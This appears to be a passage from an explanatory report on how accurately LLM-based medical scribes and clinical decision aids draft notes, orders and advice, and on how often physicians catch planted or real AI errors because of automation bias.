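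About two thirds of the older model's errors and more than half of the newer model's were in the plan, the part of the note that contains the orders. Both models left out an instruction to continue oxycodone, a strong painkiller. Both also recorded that the team would start hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, later that day, but not that someone first had to confirm with the patient that they took it at home. The older model left out a blood test due at 2 p.m. The newer one wrote that the patient needed no transfusion, which nobody had discussed.

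The three physicians also rated how much harm each error could do, using a scale adapted from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found no errors that could cause severe harm and only one that could cause moderate harm, in one of the older model's five notes. Errors that could cause slight harm were more common, with about 25 per case for the older model and 15 for the newer.

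These ratings are reassuring for notes, but they may not carry over to orders. If a note leaves out the oxycodone, the nurse can still give it, because the order is already in the record. If software builds the orders from the same faulty text, the patient may not get the drug. The study is also limited because two of the three judges had helped develop the prompt, and the three agreed only moderately on how to classify the details (kappa 0.58) until they talked through their differences. People had reviewed the transcripts beforehand, so the results provide little information about mishearing.

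The rate of missing details depends a lot on what counts as missing. Verma and colleagues counted only details that someone had said during the rounds. The Amazon audit of primary-care visits also counted facts that were only in the chart or that nobody had said aloud, which is the main reason it found more than half missing. A physician who signs a draft has to add both the facts the model left out and those it never received.

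Commercial products made more alarming mistakes in a test by Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency. The agency gave the same two simulated recordings to each company that wanted to sell scribes to Ontario's clinicians, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes the results for the 20 vendors that won approval. Twelve vendors' scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, including blood tests, referrals for therapy and a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

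The 60% figure is a share of vendors, not of notes. Each of the 20 vendors submitted two notes, so between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes must have had a wrong drug. That range applies only to the two recordings, and all twelve vendors may have got the same difficult name wrong. The test is also out of date, because the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025. On the other hand, vendors produced their notes without supervision. They had to declare that they had not edited them, but as the Auditor General of Ontario points out, they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a scribe could get the drug wrong and still win approval.

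Ontario officials said they had no reports of patient harm among the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is weak evidence of safety. Physicians may be correcting errors before they cause harm, but harm may also go unreported because nobody traces a wrong prescription back to an error in a note.

The English cases show that errors reach patients, but they don't give an error rate. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) takes its evidence on errors from 44 stories that members of the public chose to send in. Several patients had noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. Some contributors thought scribes were an improvement, and one found the letter to their GP more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes produce more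 or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes. The Ontario test and the intensive care study don't settle this, because neither included notes that physicians wrote from the same conversations.

### Errors in diagnoses

A scribe can make the same kinds of errors with diagnoses as with drugs. In the intensive care study, errors were much rarer in the assessment, the part of the note for diagnoses and their likely causes, than in the plan. Assessment errors affected 2.0% of all details with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

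Some of these errors could still mislead. The older model left out the team's suspicion that opioids had made a patient too drowsy. The newer model listed infection and the stay in intensive care as possible causes of a patient's confusion, although nobody had raised either. Both are sensible suggestions, and a physician might well agree, but someone who reads the note the next day would assume that the team had considered them, and perhaps even that someone was already looking for an infection. The note doesn't show which diagnoses the model recorded from the conversation and which it suggested itself.

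False diagnoses have reached patients' records. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool's errors got into a patient's file in the UK's health service. A clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters the record, but the practice seems not to have corrected the mistakes first. A person who wrote to Healthwatch England spotted a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary because they worked in healthcare. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

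To measure how often AI suggests the wrong diagnosis, researchers need to know what the patient really had and decide how to score a list that ranks the right disease third. They can avoid these problems by grading the actions the AI recommends instead. A model that diagnoses a patient with pneumonia but also recommends a test for a blood clot in the lung would do well even if the clot turned out to be the cause of the symptoms. But the resulting score doesn't include a separate error rate for diagnoses.

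### Errors in treatment advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded AI advice by the actions it recommended. They took 100 written questions that primary-care physicians had sent to Stanford specialists in ten fields, from allergy to neurology, and changed details to protect the patients. In the mid-2026 version of the study, they tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation.

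Eight LLMs proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians cut the combined list to 4,249 to build the answer key. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9. A plan contains an error if it omits an action that scored 7 or more or includes one that scored 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Another LLM compared each plan with this key, and its judgments matched those of physicians about as closely as physicians' judgments matched each other.

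Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better than that, although a physician who is waiting for a specialist can still treat the patient.

The high share of missing items partly reflects strict grading, which often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items concerned follow-up or what to tell the patient, which a physician might do anyway. Wu and colleagues say their absolute rates describe this set of cases, not how often patients come to harm. The questions were also harder than those in an ordinary clinic visit, since a physician had found each one difficult enough to ask a specialist.

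In other respects the test was easier than working from a recorded visit. A physician had already picked out the relevant facts and written them down, and the researchers added details where a case lacked them. If a model needed to know about a patient's kidneys to avoid wrongly recommending nitrofurantoin, the case description probably included that information. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, for example by adding an old illness. All the models did worse on these variants. Conversations in a clinic are full of such details, so models may well do worse there too.

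A wrong plan can look careful. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to nivolumab, a cancer drug given by infusion. Her skin had turned blue and her blood pressure had become unstable, but she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's plan was to hold the next dose, contact her cancer specialist and refer her urgently to an allergist. The plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was to go ahead with the infusion at a slower rate, with three drugs to prevent a reaction, checks every 15 minutes and a warning to the patient about the risk. The researchers present the Gemini plan as an example of a weak answer. A physician in a hurry could easily take its precautions as evidence that it was safe.

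The study is less informative about doses. A plan that names the right drug but gets the dose or duration wrong can earn half credit in the main score, so the score may not distinguish small errors from dangerous ones.

### Can the models recognise a bad prescription?

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 LLMs, most released between late 2024 and mid-2025, on questions from textbooks for clinical pharmacists. The models had to recognise problems in prescriptions, including wrong doses, interactions, duplicate drugs and known allergies, rather than choose drugs themselves. A model that misses such problems may well introduce them in its own proposals.

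The researchers compared the models with 27 hospital pharmacists on 100 questions. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books. Grok 4 answered 94.1% of the questions with one correct option, while the pharmacists averaged between 83.3% and 90.2%, depending on their rank. On questions with several correct options, the best model got 80% completely right, while every group of pharmacists got less than 24%. There were only ten of these questions, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

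The other 39 questions were closer to real work because they offered no answer options. The model or pharmacist had to read the patient's details and the prescription, identify the type of problem and propose a solution. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.1 out of 100, and the pharmacists averaged between 24.5 and 32.2. An automatic scorer compared the answers with key points that pharmacists had taken from the textbooks, and an answer that named the wrong type of problem got zero even if the proposed solution was sensible. Nobody judged how much harm the missed problems could do, so the scores don't measure what share of dangerous prescriptions Gemini would let through.

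The drop from 94 to 43 is still a reason to be cautious about exam results. A multiple-choice question reveals that there is a problem and lists the possible answers, but in a clinic the model has to notice the problem unprompted. The comparison with pharmacists also favors the models more than it appears to, because pharmacists normally use reference works and the textbook cases may have been in the models' training data.

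Older studies reported worse results. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* (Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that AI tools often gave inaccurate or incomplete answers about drugs, especially to complex questions. In one study, ChatGPT 3.5 made up references. The review appeared in March 2026, but its literature search ended in January 2025 and many of the studies used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4, so its results are mostly of historical interest.

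Yang and colleagues' results will become outdated in the same way, but one limit of their test applies to any model. The questions without answer options gave the patient's details along with the prescription, whereas a clinic's record can lack the decisive fact, as Ruth's doesn't mention that she takes warfarin.

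## What did automation bias look like in prescribing before language models?

Physicians were missing computers' mistakes long before LLMs arrived. In an Australian experiment published in 2017, medical students missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions when they had no alert system, and 78% when they had one that failed to flag the danger. British GPs changed correct prescriptions to wrong ones after bad advice from a computer. Patients took heart drugs they didn't need because software had misread their electrocardiograms. Like the people using these systems, Ruth Keller's physician has to notice the computer's mistakes when she signs an order.

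### What counts as automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots and cockpit automation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition, in which people use the machine's cue as a mental shortcut instead of checking for themselves.

This definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, not whether the decision is right. A physician who signs a correct order without reading it shows automation bias, even though nobody is harmed. If she checks a wrong order carefully but signs it because she doesn't know the drug well enough, the problem is her lack of knowledge, not automation bias. Researchers can't observe this difference directly, so they compare people who get wrong advice with people who get none. Only the extra mistakes in the first group count as evidence of bias, because people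 also make many mistakes without advice.

With prescribing alerts, a commission error usually means withholding a needed drug because of a false alarm. An omission error means prescribing something dangerous because no alert appeared. Ruth's unrecorded warfarin makes an omission error more likely, because her physician may take the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety trade publication PSQH, lists three proposed causes of automation bias, all of which lead to less checking. People tend to take the route that needs the least thought, they often believe that a computer analyses better than they do, and they may put in less effort when a machine shares the responsibility.

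Less checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants looked at all the information that would have exposed the machine's error and then followed the machine anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The distinction matters for sign-off because software that makes physicians open the transcript might help those who otherwise wouldn't look to catch more errors, but it would do little for those who look and still miss them. Researchers haven't settled which causes operate in which circumstances.

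LLMs might worsen automation bias because their output is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

### An experiment with faulty alerts

Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could look up any drug within the system in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference.

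In three of each student's cases, the software correctly flagged only the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The other three had no alerts, and the researchers told the students so and advised them to use the reference. Which cases got which kind of alert was random. When an alert appeared, the student could remove the drug or give a reason for keeping it.

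| Alerts | Missed the dangerous prescription | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

In Lyell and colleagues' study, students missed 77.8% of errors with wrong alerts and 49.1% without alerts. Lyell and colleagues describe this as "28.7% more", but the difference is 28.7 percentage points, or about 58% in relative terms. The gap in how often students withheld safe drugs was 56.9 percentage points.

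Correct alerts cut the rate of missed dangerous prescriptions by 40.8 percentage points. If students always behaved as they did in this study, the software would have to overlook about 59% of dangerous prescriptions before students missed more with it than without it. This estimate ignores the harm from false alarms and assumes that people check equally hard however accurate the software has been. That assumption is probably wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures.

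Before the students started, the researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and trust it if the two disagreed. In fact, half of each student's cases with alerts had wrong ones, so anyone who checked regularly would soon have had reason to distrust the software.

The students also did not always follow the alerts. Even when an alert was correct, they prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases, and some gave reasons such as "patient usual dose". Students who rightly kept a safe drug after a false alarm often explained that they had checked the reference and it listed no such problem.

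The researchers also tested whether interruptions and complexity increased automation bias. In some cases, a dose calculation interrupted the student. Complex cases contained 17 pieces of information, such as symptoms and test results, while simple ones contained six. Neither interruptions nor complexity made a measurable difference. When the alerts were wrong, students missed 79.2% of the dangers in simple cases, 79.3% in simple cases with an interruption and 75.0% in complex cases.

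These results are weak evidence that a busy clinic is harmless. Without alerts, students missed nearly as many dangers in the simple cases (45.8%) as in the complex ones (48.3%), so the complex cases may not have been much harder. Students could also still see the half-finished order on the screen after an interruption, so they had less to remember than a physician who leaves an order to deal with another patient.

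Lyell and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates for real clinics. The students were 24 years old on average, only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing, and no patient could come to harm. The figure for false alarms is especially doubtful outside the laboratory. Practising physicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they override most of them, so they may be much less likely than these students to reject a safe drug because of a false alarm.

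Another problem is that missed dangers and false alarms always occurred in the same case. A student who had just dealt with an alert may have assumed that the software had found the only problem. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of a missing alert alone.

The biggest difference from an AI scribe is that this software warned about drugs but didn't suggest them. The student entered the drugs listed in the case, and the software checked the student's work. When a scribe proposes an order, the physician checks the software's work. The findings on missed dangers apply better to scribes than the findings on false alarms do, because a physician can't see an order the scribe failed to prepare, just as the student couldn't see a missing alert.

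### Did the students look?

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, measured how much medical students used drug references while prescribing. Students spent less time viewing the references when they had decision support than when they didn't. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. This fits the theory that people delegate checking to the machine, but the link is a correlation, and weaker students may both check less and know less.

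In the 2017 experiment, the interruption was designed to appear only while a student was viewing drug information. It appeared in 84 of the 120 cases meant to include it without alerts, and in 116 of the 120 with wrong alerts. Almost every student with wrong alerts therefore seems to have opened the drug information at least once, and 79.3% of those students still missed the dangerous drug.

The most likely explanation is that the students looked up the wrong drug. Each alert gave direct access to the reference for the drug it concerned, which in these cases was the safe one. Students may have read about that drug and skipped the others, which would also explain why they opened the reference more often but spent less time on it. Neither paper's main figures can confirm this. If this is right, an alert can change what a physician checks as well as reduce how much she checks, and a screen full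 of proposed orders could do the same by drawing her attention to the items on it.

### When the computer suggests the drug

An experiment with British GPs tested advice closer to what an LLM gives when it proposes a treatment. For her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) had 26 GPs read 20 short written cases each. For each case, the GP wrote a prescription and rated their confidence in it, saw advice from a simulated computer system, and then prescribed again. The advice named a drug, a dose and a frequency, and was wrong in six of the 20 cases.

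In one case, a 23-year-old man had banged his elbow six weeks earlier. The elbow was now red and swollen, he had a fever, and fluid from the swelling had a very high white blood cell count, which is a sign of infection. He needed flucloxacillin, an antibiotic. The wrong answers included ibuprofen, which would have eased the pain but left the infection untreated.

The advice helped overall. The GPs got 262 of the 520 prescriptions right before seeing the advice and 303 after. They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions but changed 27 right ones to wrong ones.

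Those 27 cases are the measure of automation bias. The rate is usually given as 5.2% of all 520 cases, compared with 6 to 11% in earlier studies that Goddard reviewed. But the advice was correct in 364 of the 520 cases. Among the 156 cases with wrong advice, the rate was 17.3%.

Even that figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it includes cases where the GP's first answer was already wrong and there was no right answer to lose. About half of all first answers were right. If the same was true of the cases with wrong advice, the GPs had about 79 right answers to lose there and lost 27 of them, or roughly a third. By the same reasoning, correct advice could have fixed about 180 wrong answers and fixed 68 of them, or 38%. The GPs seem to have accepted wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice.

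Goddard's own test supports this. The GPs changed 95 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 28.4% of these changes were for the worse, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. She concludes that the GPs did no better than chance at distinguishing good advice from bad. Their answers improved overall because most of the advice was right. This is a problem for sign-off, which depends on physicians rejecting bad proposals and keeping good ones.

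The problem was widespread, with 15 of the 26 GPs changing at least one right answer to a wrong one. None of the GPs said they always followed the advice. Four described it as unreliable, yet all four changed some prescriptions after seeing it, and two of them changed one or two right answers to wrong ones. One pilot participant changed a correct antidepressant to a wrong one and reported "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

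The GPs were more likely to change a prescription they felt unsure about, and those who trusted this particular system more switched more often. After seeing the advice, the GPs became slightly more confident on average, from 4.36 to 4.54 on a six-point scale, even though the system was wrong in nearly a third of cases.

The study has serious weaknesses. A mailing company sent 3,005 invitations, only 119 recipients opened them, and the 26 GPs who finished may not be typical. They worked from written cases and couldn't question or examine patients. Three experts who marked a sample of 20 answers agreed only 85% of the time, so whether some of the 27 answers counted as changing from right to wrong really did so may be a matter of opinion.

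The GPs may have been more resistant to automation bias than physicians who use AI suggestions, because each GP committed to an answer before seeing the computer's. A physician who sees the software's proposal first may never form her own answer. Goddard's design can't detect this failure because it counts only changed answers.

A more recent experiment had more reassuring results. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), from the research network CAMO-Net, describes a test of an AI system that advises when to switch a patient from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. In most cases, clinicians made similar decisions with and without the system, and they were able to recognise and ignore its wrong recommendations. CAMO-Net takes this as a challenge to fears of automation bias. The result may differ from Goddard's partly because the clinicians were choosing between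 two familiar options, which makes a wrong recommendation easier to recognise than when choosing among dozens of drugs and doses.

The clinicians did follow one kind of advice significantly more often, which was to leave the patient on the intravenous drug, the cautious choice. The false alarms in the Australian experiment also advised caution, and they had a larger effect than the missing alerts. People may find it easier to accept a machine's advice to hold back because holding back feels safe, but a patient can also be harmed by not getting a drug.

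### Wrong readings in real patients

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and for decades ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis along with the tracing. A physician is supposed to check that diagnosis before acting on it. This makes ECGs the best older example of physicians signing off on a machine's diagnoses of real patients.

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The computer was wrong about 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, or 24%, the physician who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients got drugs they didn't need, including anticoagulants (blood thinners such as warfarin). The wrong reading also led to a final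 diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation for 43 patients.

The catch rate was therefore 76%. It was 85% in a Korean hospital study, *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), but much lower in Swedish primary care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) found 89 wrong readings among 988. The records included the physician's own interpretation for 77 of these, and the physician had accepted the computer's mistake in 36 of the 77, or 47%.

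Twelve of the Swedish patients started taking anticoagulants because of the mistake. None had a major bleed, according to their records. In five of them, the diagnosis that the first physician had let through was later corrected at a follow-up or by the regional service that supervises these drugs.

Neither study shows how the physicians would have read the same tracings without a computer's reading, so the 24% and 47% can't be taken as rates of automation bias. Some would have misread the tracings anyway. Lindow and colleagues point out that several of the wrong readings were hard to recognise, and that primary-care physicians can't be expected to have a specialist's skill with ECGs.

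To separate bias from lack of skill, researchers need to compare performance with and without the computer's help, as Lyell and colleagues did with their students. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without the computer's diagnosis. Seeing the diagnosis raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68% on tracings the computer got right, and lowered their accuracy from 57% to 48% on tracings the computer got wrong. So the wrong diagnoses misled some residents, but most of the mistakes on those tracings would probably have happened anyway.

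The remedy for a low catch rate therefore depends on its cause. If a physician signs a wrong order because the computer's answer swayed her, hiding that answer until she has made up her mind might help. If she signs because she can't tell that the order is wrong, she needs better information or a colleague who knows more. In the Swedish study, physicians asked a cardiologist for a second opinion on nine of the wrong readings, and the cardiologist corrected all nine.

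### Does experience help?

Lyell's students were beginners, but Goddard's study of GPs didn't clearly show that experience protects against automation bias. GPs with more years in practice changed their prescriptions less often, which would lead them to resist good advice as well as bad. They weren't significantly more accurate before or after the advice. They also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

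*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with breast X-rays in which experience had a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
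|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the baseline is how radiologists performed with correct suggestions, not how they performed alone. The review also cautions against applying the figures to everyday practice, because the system was simulated and wrong so often. Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, though they did more than twice as well as the least experienced.

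## Do physicians catch errors planted in AI suggestions?

In experiments published since 2025, clinicians caught between a third and 83% of the wrong AI suggestions that researchers had planted. The rate was highest among intensive care physicians who saw extreme drug doses and lowest among primary-care physicians who reviewed AI-written messages to patients. No experiment tested the task Ruth Keller's physician faces, signing a prescription that an LLM has prepared.

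### How the method works

Measuring how often physicians catch AI errors requires knowing which proposals are wrong. In a clinic, nobody knows this, because an error that the physician misses usually leaves no trace. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), an LLM reviewed the medication of 277 patients and flagged all 206 in whom the reviewing clinician found a problem that needed action. But the clinician could see the LLM's output while deciding, so if both overlooked the same dangerous drug, the study would count that patient as correctly cleared. According to the paper, this arrangement probably inflated the agreement between the clinician and the LLM.

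Planted errors avoid this difficulty. Researchers write cases with known answers and prepare AI suggestions for them, some deliberately wrong. Participants review all the suggestions without knowing which are wrong. They usually see some correct ones first, because few people would trust a tool that failed at the start.

The catch rate alone can mislead, since a physician who rejected every suggestion would catch every error but be useless as a reviewer. A good study therefore also reports how many correct suggestions the participants rejected.

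A low catch rate alone doesn't prove automation bias, any more than it did for the misread ECGs. To test for it, researchers can count how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as Goddard did with British GPs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, calls these cases negative consultations. Researchers can also include a comparison group that never sees the wrong suggestion. Cusacovich and colleagues report that when Medsys, the Spanish diagnostic assistant, was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant.

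### Dangerous doses at the bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues used a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician assessed each patient and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses that an AI had supposedly recommended.

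The researchers had written these recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two called for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One example recommended a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

The physicians could revise their doses after seeing the AI's recommendation. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

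The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose, but the experiment didn't test this. The abstract compares the 92% with 29% for the safe recommendations, which leaves out requests for help. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%, because both figures leave out those requests. Physicians asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations too, and in 40% of cases they had wanted it before they saw any recommendation.

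Physicians may have rejected some of the safe doses out of reasonable disagreement. Nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own choices varied widely even with identical information. A dose that the researchers considered safe could look wrong to a physician who had just chosen a very different one.

Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians give some idea of how they spotted the dangerous doses. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to investigate. They seem to have noticed that the dose was far from what they expected, which was enough in this experiment. Noticing unusual doses would be less useful when a dose is normal for most patients but wrong for the one being treated.

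A physician can also reject a dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this influence with the formula

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

where 0 means that the physician ignored the advice and 1 means that she adopted it fully. Suppose she first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.50, and she settles on 0.20. The influence is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. She would count as having stopped the unsafe dose, although she has doubled her own. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe recommendations, so the 83% may make the physicians look more resistant than they were.

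Colleagues can also talk physicians out of a correct rejection. Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted a dose they had wanted to stop.

This is the only one of these experiments in which the AI proposed drug doses, but the task differed from signing a prescription. The physicians answered a hypothetical question about automatic treatment, and they had no time pressure. Intensive care physicians also don't usually set hourly doses. They set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could make physicians appear better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice.

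### AI-written messages to patients

Primary-care physicians did much worse in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty of them, from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from invented patients. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed two thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, as epocrates reports, and only one physician dealt with all four.

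Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Only one of the four drafts misspelled a drug's name. Another gave faulty advice about vaccination, and the other two missed an emergency.

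Diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood, can kill a child who isn't treated quickly. It often causes vomiting, so a parent can easily mistake it for a stomach infection. The AI's draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem. A physician who checked the draft only for false statements might have found none, because the advice could be good for a child who did have a virus. To catch the error, the physician had to return to the parent's message and work out what was wrong with the child.

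Medical Economics reports that 35 to 45% of participants, or seven to nine physicians, sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 failed to correct each error, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in or corrected it inadequately. A clinic that counts edits to check whether its physicians are reviewing AI drafts could therefore be falsely reassured.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% considered its drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. That is plausible, but the study had no group that wrote replies without AI drafts. Some of the physicians might have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis on their own, so the catch rate doesn't show how many of the misses the AI caused.

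A message also goes through fewer checks than a prescription. In an order, the misspelled name would either match nothing on the clinic's drug list or be changed to the name of a real drug. The EHR's checks might not catch the two missed emergencies, because an order for a stomach remedy can pass every drug check even when the child has ketoacidosis.

### Wrong diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

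The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, selected at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group then graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

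| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the gaps between the raw averages. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. That range is wide, but it leaves little doubt that the errors did harm.

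These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That would be about a third fewer correct diagnoses than they could have made with good advice. The adjusted difference would imply a larger loss.

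The 62% probably overstates the catch rate, because some physicians may have reached the right diagnosis without reading the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Wrong recommendations therefore probably affected the physicians who read them more than the averages suggest.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias, but their comparison can't establish how much, because the control group had correct advice from ChatGPT. A physician in the other group who misdiagnosed a case with flawed advice may have followed that advice, or she may have been unable to solve the case without good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated these explanations. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it, but it does show that the course didn't make physicians immune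 to the errors. The trial measured diagnoses on paper, and a physician who writes down the wrong diagnosis might still notice the mistake when she has to choose a drug.

A pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used a task closer to sign-off. Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians read 21 short cases, each with an AI-written diagnosis and recommendation, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

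The second figure is somewhat too high. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers from this group as rejections. Without the missing answers, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Over the whole series, they accepted wrong recommendations at a higher rate than this, even though the AI was wrong more than half the time and the feedback soon gave them good reason to doubt it. The cases differed in content, so this doesn't show that the participants became less careful, but feedback didn't stop them from accepting wrong recommendations.

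They also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was right. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale. So on average they responded to signs of error, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues point out that these averages don't show that individual participants recognised an error and accepted it anyway. Even so, if clinicians report little trust in bad advice in a survey, a hospital can't infer from that how often they will reject it.

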